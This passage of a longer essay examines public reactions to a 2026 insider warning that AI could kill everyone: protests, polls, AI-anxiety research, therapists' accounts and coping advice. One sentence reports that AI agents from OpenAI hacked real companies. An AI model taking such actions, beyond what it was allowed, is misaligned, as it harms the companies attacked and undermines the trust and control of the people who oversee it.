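Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left people anxious and unsure what to do. Witte's model predicts that people in this state will respond with avoidance. Coxon did suggest a remedy, a temporary ban on making models more capable, but only governments can impose one, so readers who agreed with him still had to work out what they could do themselves.

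Some people outside the AI companies have done much more than sign a letter. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop developing more powerful models if its rivals did too, but it made no such promise. The strikes show that fear of AI can lead people to make extreme personal sacrifices, but only a handful took part.

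A few people have threatened or used violence. *WIRED* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man formerly linked to the protest group Stop AI, which said it remained committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Federal prosecutors said he had written about the danger of AI to humanity. Two alleged offenders are almost no evidence about the millions of other people who have heard the warning. But anyone who tells a large audience that a particular company is about to kill everyone should expect that a few listeners may decide violence is justified, and should say clearly that it isn't.

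By far the most effective public action on AI has been about data centres rather than catastrophe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a count of at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. A later poll found that 77 percent of people worried about higher electricity rates. These campaigns fit well with the argument that concrete harms mobilise people. They concerned bills and neighbourhoods, and residents could attend a meeting to stop a particular building. They also gained momentum months before Coxon resigned.

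### Fear that led people to build AI

Some of the people most worried about AI have responded by building it. Altman co-founded OpenAI the same year he published his warning. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had probably done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI. Altman may have been teasing him, but ambitious people who hear that AI could kill everyone also hear that it could be extraordinarily powerful.

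Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. A simplified example shows how that can seem reasonable. Suppose a careless company is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful company would have a 10 percent chance. If you found a careful company that has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk is:

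0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

Your company has cut the risk by a quarter. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. Suppose the race adds six percentage points to the danger from either company:

0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 16% = 21%

Now founding the company has made things slightly worse. In this example, building is the safer choice only if the race adds less than five points. Nobody can measure how much the race adds, and founders have an incentive to guess low, since a low guess favours building, which may also make them rich and famous.

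Two people can be equally frightened of AI and equally well informed, yet one may found an AI company and the other resign from it. More fear wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether another competitor reduces the danger. Campaigners who hope fear will lead people to oppose AI development also need to argue that opposing it is the right response.

### Did people's priorities change after September 2026?

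The search data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* end a year before Coxon's posts. The closest later measure, views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, rose tenfold in the week of his warning, so attention clearly increased. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Opinions seem to have changed much less. The share of people in that poll who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll questioned 1,277 people, and if the August poll was about the same size, the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

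Other dramatic figures from the same weeks have no comparable earlier figure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers a Politico survey carried out from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The 63 percent is the sum of all three, and measures perceived risk rather than fear. It doesn't show a rise from the 53 percent in the Yahoo survey of October 2025, because that survey asked how likely the outcome was and offered different answers.

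Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI. They were more worried about other people using AI to do harm. This matches the message test, in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk.

There is little sign that AI rose much in voters' priorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it a central issue in the November midterm elections, mainly because of electricity bills and jobs, but the pre-election survey in EconoTimes ranked it well down the list. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the economy, health care and the war with Iran at the top. That Gallup poll is weak evidence about AI either way, because it covered 11 topics and the six named in UA.News' *Gallup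 names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* don't include AI.

Politicians reacted faster than voters changed their priorities. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development, and a week later he headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A warning can influence legislators without first changing what most voters care about. But by late September, little federal action had followed, and the House of Representatives was away until November.

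### Why did this warning spread when others hadn't?

Several insiders had resigned or spoken out over safety before Coxon. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. If all three posted the same message, something else must explain the difference in views.

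Coxon's warning was more concrete and frightening than Leike's or Sharma's, though Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, and by when. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril". The success of Coxon's warning could therefore count as evidence that blunt warnings work. But Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate far better known than Coxon, left Google in 2023 and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, without setting off a similar response.

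Circumstances had also changed. Most Americans had turned against new data centres early in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27 percent. OpenAI's agents had hacked real companies that summer, and Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Any of these could have made people more willing to believe him, or just more willing to share bad news about AI companies.

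Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and make it more plausible to others. A post that happens to get noticed early can start a cascade while a similar post gets little attention. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

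News outlets also mixed the explanations together. Someone who read about extinction in September 2026 probably read about hacking, electricity prices and jobs in the same article, so a poll on AI the following week would have recorded their reaction to all of it. Polling companies could learn more by asking the people they questioned in August the same questions again, along with which stories they had seen. Schofield and Pavelchak did something similar for *The Day After*, but they knew the broadcast date in advance.

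## When does fear of AI catastrophe become distress?

Pollsters often ask whether people worry about AI, but rarely whether the worry keeps them awake. Someone who has slept badly for weeks because of it might answer "very concerned", and so might someone who thinks about AI for a minute when it comes up on the news. Only the first person's fear has become distress, because it persists and interferes with sleep.

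### Most worry about AI isn't about extinction

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. McClain and Park report that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021.

| Survey | All adults more concerned than excited | Adults aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% |
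| Summer 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Among all adults, nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who are concerned has barely changed since, although AI models have become far more capable. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising. The comparison with 2021 is slightly rough because that year's survey used different wording and began by explaining what AI programs do (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey also came before the warnings of September 2026.

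These figures don't measure how many people fear for their lives. Young adults may be thinking mostly about work, since 73 percent of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey, found that 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. Anyone who thought AI would kill everyone in that time should have expected both, so at least some of the pessimists had other harms in mind.

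When people describe their fears of AI in their own words, they mention jobs far more often than catastrophe. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans to write down what they feared and hoped from AI. Grouped by theme, the answers mentioned lost jobs 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Fearing an uncontrollable AI doesn't necessarily mean fearing that it will kill everyone. The paper's abstract emphasizes the fear of AI getting out of control, which is misleading about what participants mentioned most. Participants also rated their fear and hope from 0 to 10, with 10 on the fear scale meaning "terrified", and on average they were slightly more hopeful than fearful.

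An open question can miss a fear that someone has but doesn't think of while filling in a form. This may be partly why direct questions produce much higher figures, such as the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a reassuring study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article came out in March 2026, but the 402 participants answered in June 2023, when fewer people had heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. One of the two groups had also just talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, which may have made AI seem less threatening.

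In the study, people who were lonelier or higher in *neuroticism* (a tendency to become anxious or upset easily) took a more negative view of AI's effects on the world. A single survey can't show whether loneliness makes people more pessimistic about AI or whether that pessimism cuts them off from friends who don't share it.

### What do AI anxiety scales measure?

Psychologists have questionnaires for AI anxiety, but someone can get a high score without fearing a catastrophe. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, presents the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale as a representative example. People rate 21 statements from 1 to 7, according to *Clinical learning experiences and artificial intelligence–related anxiety among midwifery students*, so totals run from 21 to 147. The statements cover four topics:

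- **Learning:** worry about acquiring the skills to understand and use AI.
- **Job replacement:** worry that AI will take over people's work.
- **Sociotechnical blindness:** mistaken ideas about how far AI operates without human oversight.
- **AI configuration:** unease about what AI systems are like.

Researchers disagree on what the last topic means. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* links it to AI being opaque and unpredictable, while Jo describes it as fear of humanlike AI.

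None of the four topics is human extinction. A translator who expects to lose her job and dreads learning new software could score very high without ever thinking about it. If Colin has a secure job and finds AI models easy to use, he could score much lower and still lie awake every night worrying about extinction. Li and Huang's scheme of eight types of AI anxiety, which Jo mentions, includes one about existential risk.

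Doctors can also measure symptoms with a general questionnaire such as the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7. Jo recommends using one alongside the AI scale. Together, they would identify people who are both anxious and worried about AI, but wouldn't show that AI had made them anxious.

### A survey in which 96 percent feared death

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), researchers in Saudi Arabia, tried to measure existential anxiety about AI directly. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, they reported that 96 percent of 300 participants feared death, 92.7 percent felt anxious about meaninglessness and 87.7 percent felt guilt, which they connected with possible AI catastrophes.

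The wording doesn't support those conclusions. The researchers put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of 13 general yes-or-no statements about death, fate, guilt and similar subjects. The first was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Someone who worries about death for ordinary reasons would probably agree whether or not the prefix was there. The statements about guilt don't mention catastrophe. To find out what difference AI made, the researchers needed a second group to answer the statements without the prefix.

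The scoring probably also made the fear look more common. The 96 percent seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to either of two statements about death. Only 62 percent gave an anxious answer to the second statement, which was about being prepared for death.

Some participants may have misunderstood the form. Eighty-two percent answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", and it is hard to believe that so many really doubted it. The questionnaire was in English, and the prefix makes a simple statement confusing. Nearly half the participants also said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT, so it is odd to attribute their feelings to those developments.

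Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited people through social media in the second half of 2023, so their sample doesn't represent the Saudi public. They also excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder, to avoid counting anxiety that came from an existing condition. That was sensible, but it removed some of the people whom a fear of AI might affect most severely.

### Can a doctor call the fear excessive?

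AI anxiety isn't a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. Jo treats it as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, including anxiety, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A clinician has to judge whether a patient's fear is realistic or persistently out of proportion to the threat.

It is difficult to judge whether a patient's fear of extinction from AI is out of proportion to the threat. If a patient fears losing her job, the doctor can ask what her employer has announced and whether similar firms are hiring. No comparable facts settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. Hubinger puts the chance above 10 percent within a decade, while other specialists think the idea is absurd. A doctor who calls the fear irrational takes a side in that dispute, probably without knowing much about it.

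The effects of the fear on a patient's life are a better guide to distress than how likely the patient thinks catastrophe is. Jo suggests looking for poor sleep, worse performance at work or in studies, withdrawal from other people, and suicidal thoughts. Suppose two patients both put the risk at 10 percent. One goes to work and sees her friends at the weekend, while the other has stopped answering the phone. Only the second needs help, and the help could succeed without changing that patient's estimate.

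Jo also advises doctors to check whether a patient has lost touch with reality. Some experts think AI may kill us all one day, but a patient who is certain that a chatbot has singled him out for punishment has a different problem. It would be a bad mistake to treat him as if his fear came from reading too many forecasts about AI.

### What therapists are hearing

Newspapers began asking therapists about AI after the warnings of September 2026. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, told the New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. An Arabic version of the same article, Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, reports that most of her clients are high achievers in the technology industry, and that they worry about their careers as well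 as the future of humanity. People who work near the companies building AI probably hear about the danger more than most, so her clients may not be typical of other therapists' clients.

Rachel Wood, a therapist who trains colleagues on the psychological effects of technology, recently asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential concerns about AI. About half said yes. This is the closest thing to a count of how often therapists hear such fears, but it doesn't show how many clients have them. If 20 therapists with 40 clients each attended, and the ten who said yes had each heard the concern from one client, about 1 percent of all the clients would have raised it. If those ten had each heard it from half their clients, 25 percent would have. Therapists who attend a workshop about technology may also be more likely to have clients who talk about it.

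"Existential" can also mean several things, some of which may not involve extinction. Wood's clients often grieve over how fast and irreversibly life is changing, and some ask what value they still have when AI does their work. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, connects existential dread with a loss of control and meaning. Infobae, reporting on a Washington Post article, quotes the psychiatrist Tracy Foose describing "a form of existential terror" at realising that somebody could make a video copying her face and voice so well that even she might believe it was her.

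Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, told the Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things. Some of Sun's clients aren't distressed and are very enthusiastic about AI.

The New York Times article also describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who became distressed and thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She had read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She has *obsessive-compulsive disorder* (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts keep returning and the person feels driven to do something to relieve them. According to the article, her OCD made the distress more intense. The forecasts may have given her obsessive thoughts a new subject, but her account doesn't show that they would affect someone without OCD in the same way, or that they upset her more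 than learning about the sexual images did.

She now uses an app to ask elected officials for stronger safeguards on AI, which shows that a person can be overwhelmed by the danger and still act on it.

### How does worry keep itself going?

The woman in New Hampshire said her mind tricks her into believing that constant thinking will keep her safe. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her while she does other things. Psychologists call this *rumination*, going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly without reaching a decision. Rumination can feel like preparation, but it doesn't lead to an action that lets the person stop, as buying sandbags does for someone preparing for a flood.

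Jo points to a second habit of mind, *intolerance of uncertainty*, which means finding it very hard to bear not knowing what will happen. The review also advises doctors to ask about repeated searches for information about AI that the patient finds hard to control. Here is how these could combine in Colin:

1. He reads a forecast of catastrophe and feels dread, and what bothers him most is not knowing whether it is right.
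2. He looks for something that will settle the question, and at midnight he finds a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated.
3. He feels better, which teaches him that searching works.
4. The next day another researcher resigns and issues a warning, so the doubt comes back and he searches again.

Many worries end when people get an answer, such as a clear biopsy or an exam result. But no article can prove that AI will never kill everyone, so Colin can always find a reason to read another one. If he has come to feel that staying alert protects him, each day without a catastrophe may seem like evidence that it does.

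Colin's searching also exposes him to more of what frightened him. Li and Huang, whose work Jo summarises, describe four ways in which people come to fear AI: their own bad experiences with it, seeing or hearing about harm it has done to others, information from the media, and uncertainty about what it might do. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe or seen one happen to others, so fear of extinction has to come mainly from information and uncertainty, and Colin gets more of both every time he checks the news. The experiments on mental imagery suggest that he will feel more anxious if he pictures what he reads than if he only thinks about the words.

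Jo also warns that some patients use AI for reassurance or to avoid their feelings. In Pew's February survey, one in ten American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Someone who is terrified of AI can ask a chatbot whether it will kill them, at any hour and as often as they want.

Checking the news could plausibly worsen distress about an AI catastrophe, but this idea comes largely from research on anxiety in general. Nobody appears to have followed people who fear such a catastrophe to test it. Anxiety may instead lead people to check more. Some people, such as policy advisers, also have good reasons to read a great deal about AI, so heavy reading isn't necessarily a sign of illness.

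### Grief in people close to the field

Some of the most detailed testimony comes from young people who work on AI safety or have read a lot about it. Mahajan (2025), in *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*, describes months in which he would look at a leaf, a building or a light and cry because he didn't want a world with these things in it to end. He wondered whether his youngest cousin would get to finish high school. He felt very lonely, and on many days he wasted time in ways he calls self-destructive. He had also stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time.

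Yet he was spending hours with his friends and working until he could no longer form a sentence. He thought extraordinary times called for extraordinary effort. People asked how he was holding up, but also told him he looked happier than he had in months. When readers worried about him, he replied that the essay sounded more depressed than he had intended and that he was pretty happy most days. He thought psychological pain, in moderation, was a reasonable response to the situation. A psychiatrist who had read only the essay might have thought he was doing much worse than he said he was.

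Several readers recognised his feelings, though they had responded differently:

- One, aged 21, had spent much of the previous term in an existential and depressive cycle, and felt far less motivated than Mahajan.
- Another 21-year-old had also become depressed, but recovered through meditation and coaching, and now felt more ambitious and better able to think clearly.
- A third, about to turn 20, was nervous but mostly thrilled to be alive at such a time.

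One reader was 21 when they read an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. They spent nearly a year burned out, weeping at night as they imagined superintelligence taking away everyone they loved. At 24, they work on AI safety and find it rewarding. They still take the risk seriously and have flashes of the old terror, but they call fear "a transitional state". It helped them to think that everyone who has ever lived has died, and that this didn't make those lives meaningless.

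People who hope vivid imagining will motivate others could cite this reader, because the images came before a career in AI safety, while critics could cite the year of exhaustion that came with them. The reader doesn't say whether the fear led to the career or whether they could start the work only once the fear had eased.

The parent who feared that a young son might not reach adulthood wrote that people in this position rarely tell each other how they feel. There is no social custom for reacting to the possible end of the world, and people don't want to sound crazy by admitting to strong feelings or callous by admitting to none. The parent stayed silent mainly out of horror at thinking about the subject and at the prospect of upsetting someone else. Almost 50 years earlier, Joanna Macy had hidden her despair from the people she loved for much the same reason.

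Silence can leave people lonely even among friends. The parent had heard of people who felt isolated because nobody around them took the danger from AI seriously, and of others who sympathised both with those who took it seriously and with those who didn't, but felt they belonged to neither group. Mahajan apparently attributed his own loneliness partly to having few people nearby who had taken in the danger, and partly to things in his life unrelated to AI.

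The causes are just as mixed in the other accounts. The 21-year-old in the depressive cycle thought some of it was the ordinary angst of being young, and the one who recovered had also been through a breakup. Older readers remembered growing up with a daily fear of nuclear war, and one suspected that every generation thinks its own time is uniquely dangerous. People still in despair may also be less likely to comment than people who have recovered, which would make recovery look more common than it is.

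### Nobody knows how many people are distressed

No study appears to have measured how common clinical distress about AI catastrophe is, and none has shown that reading or imagining catastrophe scenarios causes it. Jo concludes in a review that evidence for causal links between AI anxiety in general and psychiatric symptoms remains limited. One of the few studies the review cites on this point surveyed 217 Romanian adults and found that those with more stress from AI technology were also more anxious, with stress accounting for about 12 percent of the variation in anxiety. But the study measured stress from technology in general, not fear of extinction, and it questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the stress or the anxiety came first.

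Researchers can't find out how many people are distressed by fear of AI by counting anxious people who worry about it. Suppose 10 percent of adults have an anxiety disorder for reasons unrelated to AI, and about half of all adults are more concerned than excited about AI. If people with a disorder are as likely as everyone else to be concerned, about 5 percent of adults will have both the disorder and the concern by coincidence. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, because anxious people tend to worry more about most things. A news report could wrongly describe all of these people as suffering from AI anxiety, even though their disorders have other causes.

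A better study would question a representative sample several times about their sleep, work and relationships, what they fear from AI, and how often they picture it. If people who began picturing a catastrophe went on to sleep worse than similar people who hadn't, that would be some evidence of harm, although a bad month could cause both. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, but no ethics committee should let researchers try to cause lasting distress.

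Vivid warnings could harm many people despite the lack of evidence, because even rare reactions add up in a large audience. If one person in 10,000 reacted as badly as the reader who burned out, a survey of 1,000 people would probably include no one who did, but a warning that reached ten million people would harm about a thousand of them. The true rate could be much higher or lower. Researchers who already test milder warnings could easily ask participants a week later how they have been sleeping.

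## How can people stay concerned without being overwhelmed?

A person can end their distress about AI by giving up on the problem. *Going Out With Dignity*, a forum essay, describes a brilliant mathematician who had planned to work on making AI safe but became demoralised. He now goes on meditation retreats and seems happier and more fulfilled, but he also seems to have stopped trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, which the essayist considers a shame.

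People who want to keep working or campaigning need a way to relieve their distress without ending their involvement. Nobody appears to have tested any such method on people who fear an AI catastrophe. The available advice comes from people in AI safety who describe what helped them, and from therapists and psychologists who have studied other fears.

### A mood that doesn't follow the news

In *Replacing guilt* (2015), Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, wrote that many people are driven mainly by guilt or shame, and that some feel guilty whenever they stop work before they drop from exhaustion. In another essay in the same series, he says many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to keep it in line with the state of the world. They behave like a film detective searching for a kidnapped child, who clenches his jaw tighter with each piece of bad news and can't relax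 until the child is safe.

Soares thinks matching your mood to the state of the world is a terrible plan, because a mood has only a few settings and the world contains billions of people. Anyone who matched their mood to all the world's suffering and danger would be as grim as possible for life. If they adjusted the scale to cover only the usual ups and downs, their mood would swing with events that hardly affect them, such as an economic shock in China. He recommends getting grimmer when the work in front of you gets harder and relaxing when you can, even if you are determined to change the world.

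Soares's view contradicts that of the LessWrong essayist who thinks shock is the appropriate response to the argument about AI. Soares has the better case on what is useful. Feelings respond so weakly to probabilities and numbers of deaths that nobody could keep them in proportion to the danger, and those who try may only add guilt to their fear. But feelings can also be informative. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic began with a sense that he could no longer take part, and he might have stayed if he had trained himself to ignore such feelings. One forum commenter suggests keeping in mind both the advice to detach your mood from the world and the advice to try to feel what matches reality, because either can do harm if you take it too far.

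*What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* applies similar reasoning to work. It recommends doing the obvious safety research now, but says treating AI as an emergency mostly shouldn't mean burning yourself out. People will also need things that take years to build, such as honesty with one another and practice at finishing projects.

Soares's only evidence is his own experience, and his advice assumes that people have some control over their mood. Colin, who has slept badly for weeks, would probably agree that his dread serves no purpose but still lie awake.

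### "I did the best that I could"

Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) starts from a theory that people feel all right only when they have a plan they expect to succeed. If the plan requires being alive in 30 years, news about AI can make it seem unlikely to succeed. They may then become depressed, search frantically for another plan, or deceive themselves about the danger.

Sabien's solution is to choose a different *victory condition*, a term from games for what a player must achieve to win. He often tells unhappy schoolchildren not to let their peace of mind depend on what happens in someone else's head, such as whether a stubborn parent admits to being unfair. He applies the same rule to AI. He can't control whether humanity survives, so he defines success as having done the best he could with what he had.

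Sabien is calm even though he considers it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve, and expects that nothing he tries will work. In Witte's model, someone who sees an enormous threat and no effective remedy would avoid the subject, but Sabien says he keeps trying. His account suggests that people can sometimes keep going without much confidence that their actions will work, if they judge themselves by their effort.

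"The best I could" may be a harsh standard for conscientious people, who can always think of another hour they might have worked. Sabien anticipates this objection and says that giving more was often not a real option. People prone to guilt may find that hard to believe about themselves.

Gretta Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) gives more attention to grief. Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sex problems, fears that AI or some other disaster may cut short the lives of her three children. She pictures the future she had hoped for and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she thinks about the world she now expects, and lets rage, fear and sadness build up and subside. At the peak she wonders whether she can bear it, and she always can. Afterwards she stretches, drinks some water and gets on with her life. She also tells readers that they may work on something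 unrelated to the danger, and that such work still counts.

After reading both essays, one reader replied that they were still not okay. They envied their wife, who had no idea that anyone held such beliefs, and thought they should probably leave the forum for good. Duleba wished them well and hoped they had someone to talk to who already knew about the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that his method of staying sane will help anyone else. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he writes that he stays sane because he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends a boring cliché, remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, and has simply decided to. He thinks people who tell themselves that falling apart would be natural are more likely to do it. If he is right, an exercise that presents shock as the proper response could cause some of the paralysis its readers feel.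 He makes an exception for people whose trouble comes from their brain chemistry, and thinks medication is probably easier and more effective for them.

A reader objected that people also need to know what to do, especially if they had found meaning in expecting to leave something behind. Yudkowsky answered that staying still and dying quietly was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could follow it instead. This is a minimal standard, and it helps people avoid panic more than it helps them find a sense of purpose.

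### Is the fear really about AI?

Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to think more clearly, in 2012. He left in 2018. Valentine says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. In a much-discussed essay, he argued that many people on the forum were doing the same:

1. Someone has an old pain or fear that they find unbearable.
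2. Thinking about AI doom takes their mind off it, and can be thrilling. When Valentine was most absorbed, even the way his organisation dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.
3. The old pain is still there, so they return to thoughts of doom whenever it comes back, as an alcoholic returns to drink.
4. Their body stays ready for an emergency that they can't fight or run from, and eventually some of them collapse.

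He recommends noticing when thoughts about AI return, pausing to feel your breathing and feet, and slowly getting used to the fear underneath. He claims that people who are "drunk" on doom can't see the problem clearly and make it worse when they try to help, though he does not deny that AI is dangerous.

Replies to Valentine's essay were sharply divided. One reader who had used worry about AI strategy as an escape said being able to stop had been a key step towards making progress on the problem. Others said nothing in the essay matched their experience, though they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. One critic accused Valentine of assuming that everybody else was making the mistake he had discovered in himself. A reader who already limited how much they thought about AI risk began to skim the essay, felt awful and helpless, and stopped.

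Several people objected to the all-or-nothing framing. Richard Ngo pointed out that most of the good work in history was probably done by people who were still coming to terms with their fears. Another reader questioned the idea that alarm makes sense only when your survival depends on the next few minutes. The reader gave the example of someone locked in a room without water, where the door has a five-digit code. Trying every code at one a second would take about 28 hours, so the person has time but needs to get started. Someone else replied that even then, steady work would help more than a pounding heart.

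Valentine's theory is hard to test, because he expects people's thoughts to hide the underlying fear from them. A reader who finds no old pain may have none, or may be avoiding it. Lifton's claim that calm people were numb to nuclear war is hard to test for the same reason. Valentine's theory also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, since a man can worry about fire because of something in his childhood and still have faulty wiring.

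It may still be useful to ask oneself whether dread about AI has another source. If Colin's dread gets worse after he argues with his brother, and hardly changes when a new AI model comes out, the argument deserves some of his attention. One commenter knew two people whose fear about the environment seemed to have another source. They had anxiety for other reasons, and attributing it to environmental problems kept them from getting help.

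### What therapists advise

The therapists who spoke to CBS News in September 2026 recommended limiting how much people read and watch about AI, and focusing on what they can control. They also suggested that people notice why they are looking something up, because reading to quiet a fear, unlike reading out of interest, tends to feed it. Jenny Matthews suggested that people with tightness in the chest or trouble breathing name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. This may interrupt panic, but it doesn't address the worry that caused it.

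Much of this resembles *cognitive behavioural therapy*, in which people examine anxious thoughts and change the habits that keep anxiety going. A therapist might ask Colin to put off his midnight search for reassurance by an hour, then two, so that he learns the urge will pass by itself. Many randomised trials have found that this kind of treatment reduces anxiety.

The advice to return to one's values is closer to *acceptance and commitment therapy*, which teaches people to let a frightening thought come and go without arguing with it, and to act on what matters to them while the thought is there. The Week relays a distinction between goals and values that helps explain this. A goal is something a person can reach or lose, such as a promotion or seeing a grandchild grow up. A value, such as being a loving grandparent, is a way of living that they can act on today. Sabien's victory condition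 serves much the same purpose.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues, covering 39 randomised trials, found that acceptance and commitment therapy did better than no treatment or usual care and about as well as established treatments. But patients in such trials get a course of treatment, which is different from reading a few tips in the news. They were treated for problems ranging from depression to chronic pain, but not for fear of AI.

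Some advice for AI anxiety suits fears about work much better than fears of extinction. Experts in Scientific American's *'AI Anxiety' Is on the Rise* recommended trying AI tools and learning their limits, and pointed out that many earlier fears about technology didn't come true. An illustrator worried about losing work might find that reassuring, but someone who fears a future superintelligence won't learn much from the weaknesses of today's chatbots and may be more frightened by their strengths.

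Jenny Matthews advised people to concentrate on what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". That is sensible for someone who can't sleep, but it would be bad advice for a government, because undeniable evidence of an AI catastrophe might come too late for anyone to prevent it.

### Can people picture the worst until it stops frightening them?

The party exercise is meant to increase fear, but therapists use a very similar technique to reduce it. In *imaginal exposure*, a patient repeatedly pictures what they fear, with a therapist's guidance, until it frightens them much less.

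Edna Foa developed the best-known version of imaginal exposure for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes the traumatic memory aloud, in the present tense, and then listens to a recording of the session at home. People with chronic anxiety often fear events that haven't happened, so in treatment they picture the worst outcome instead. In a 2009 German trial with 73 outpatients, Jürgen Hoyer and colleagues found that this *worry exposure* reduced anxiety more than a waiting list did, and about as much as relaxation training.

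Psychologists disagree about why exposure works. An older explanation is that people get used to a frightening image, much as they stop jumping at a noise they keep hearing. Michelle Craske and others put more weight on patients learning that they can picture the event, feel dreadful and cope.

On either explanation, picturing the party scene may be a poor way to stay alarmed. Someone who pictures it every evening may find after a few weeks that it hardly upsets them. They might still believe that AI could kill everyone but feel very little about it, more like Ruth. Colin might welcome that, but a campaigner who hoped to create lasting alarm would have reduced it instead.

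Nobody has tested whether repeatedly imagining an AI catastrophe makes it less frightening. Fear that has faded in treatment often returns after a break or in a new setting, so a scene that someone pictures once a year may stay frightening. People who become less afraid don't necessarily become less committed. One full-time researcher avoids picturing doom but still works on the problem every day.

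Repetition can dull fear, but Colin's nightly worrying hasn't cured him. The psychologist Thomas Borkovec proposed that people worry mostly in words, which keeps them from fully picturing what upsets them most and so prevents the fear from fading. Colin also interrupts his worrying to search for reassurance just as his dread peaks, so he never learns that it would have passed.

These details make supervision important:

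| | Imaginal exposure with a therapist | The party exercise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce fear | To increase it |
| Before starting | The therapist checks for problems that could make it unsafe | Readers decide for themselves whether they are ready |
| The scene | The patient's own fear, often starting with an easier version | Friends dying, with any detail that makes it more plausible |
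| When fear peaks | The therapist helps the patient stay with it | The reader may stop there and avoid the subject afterwards |
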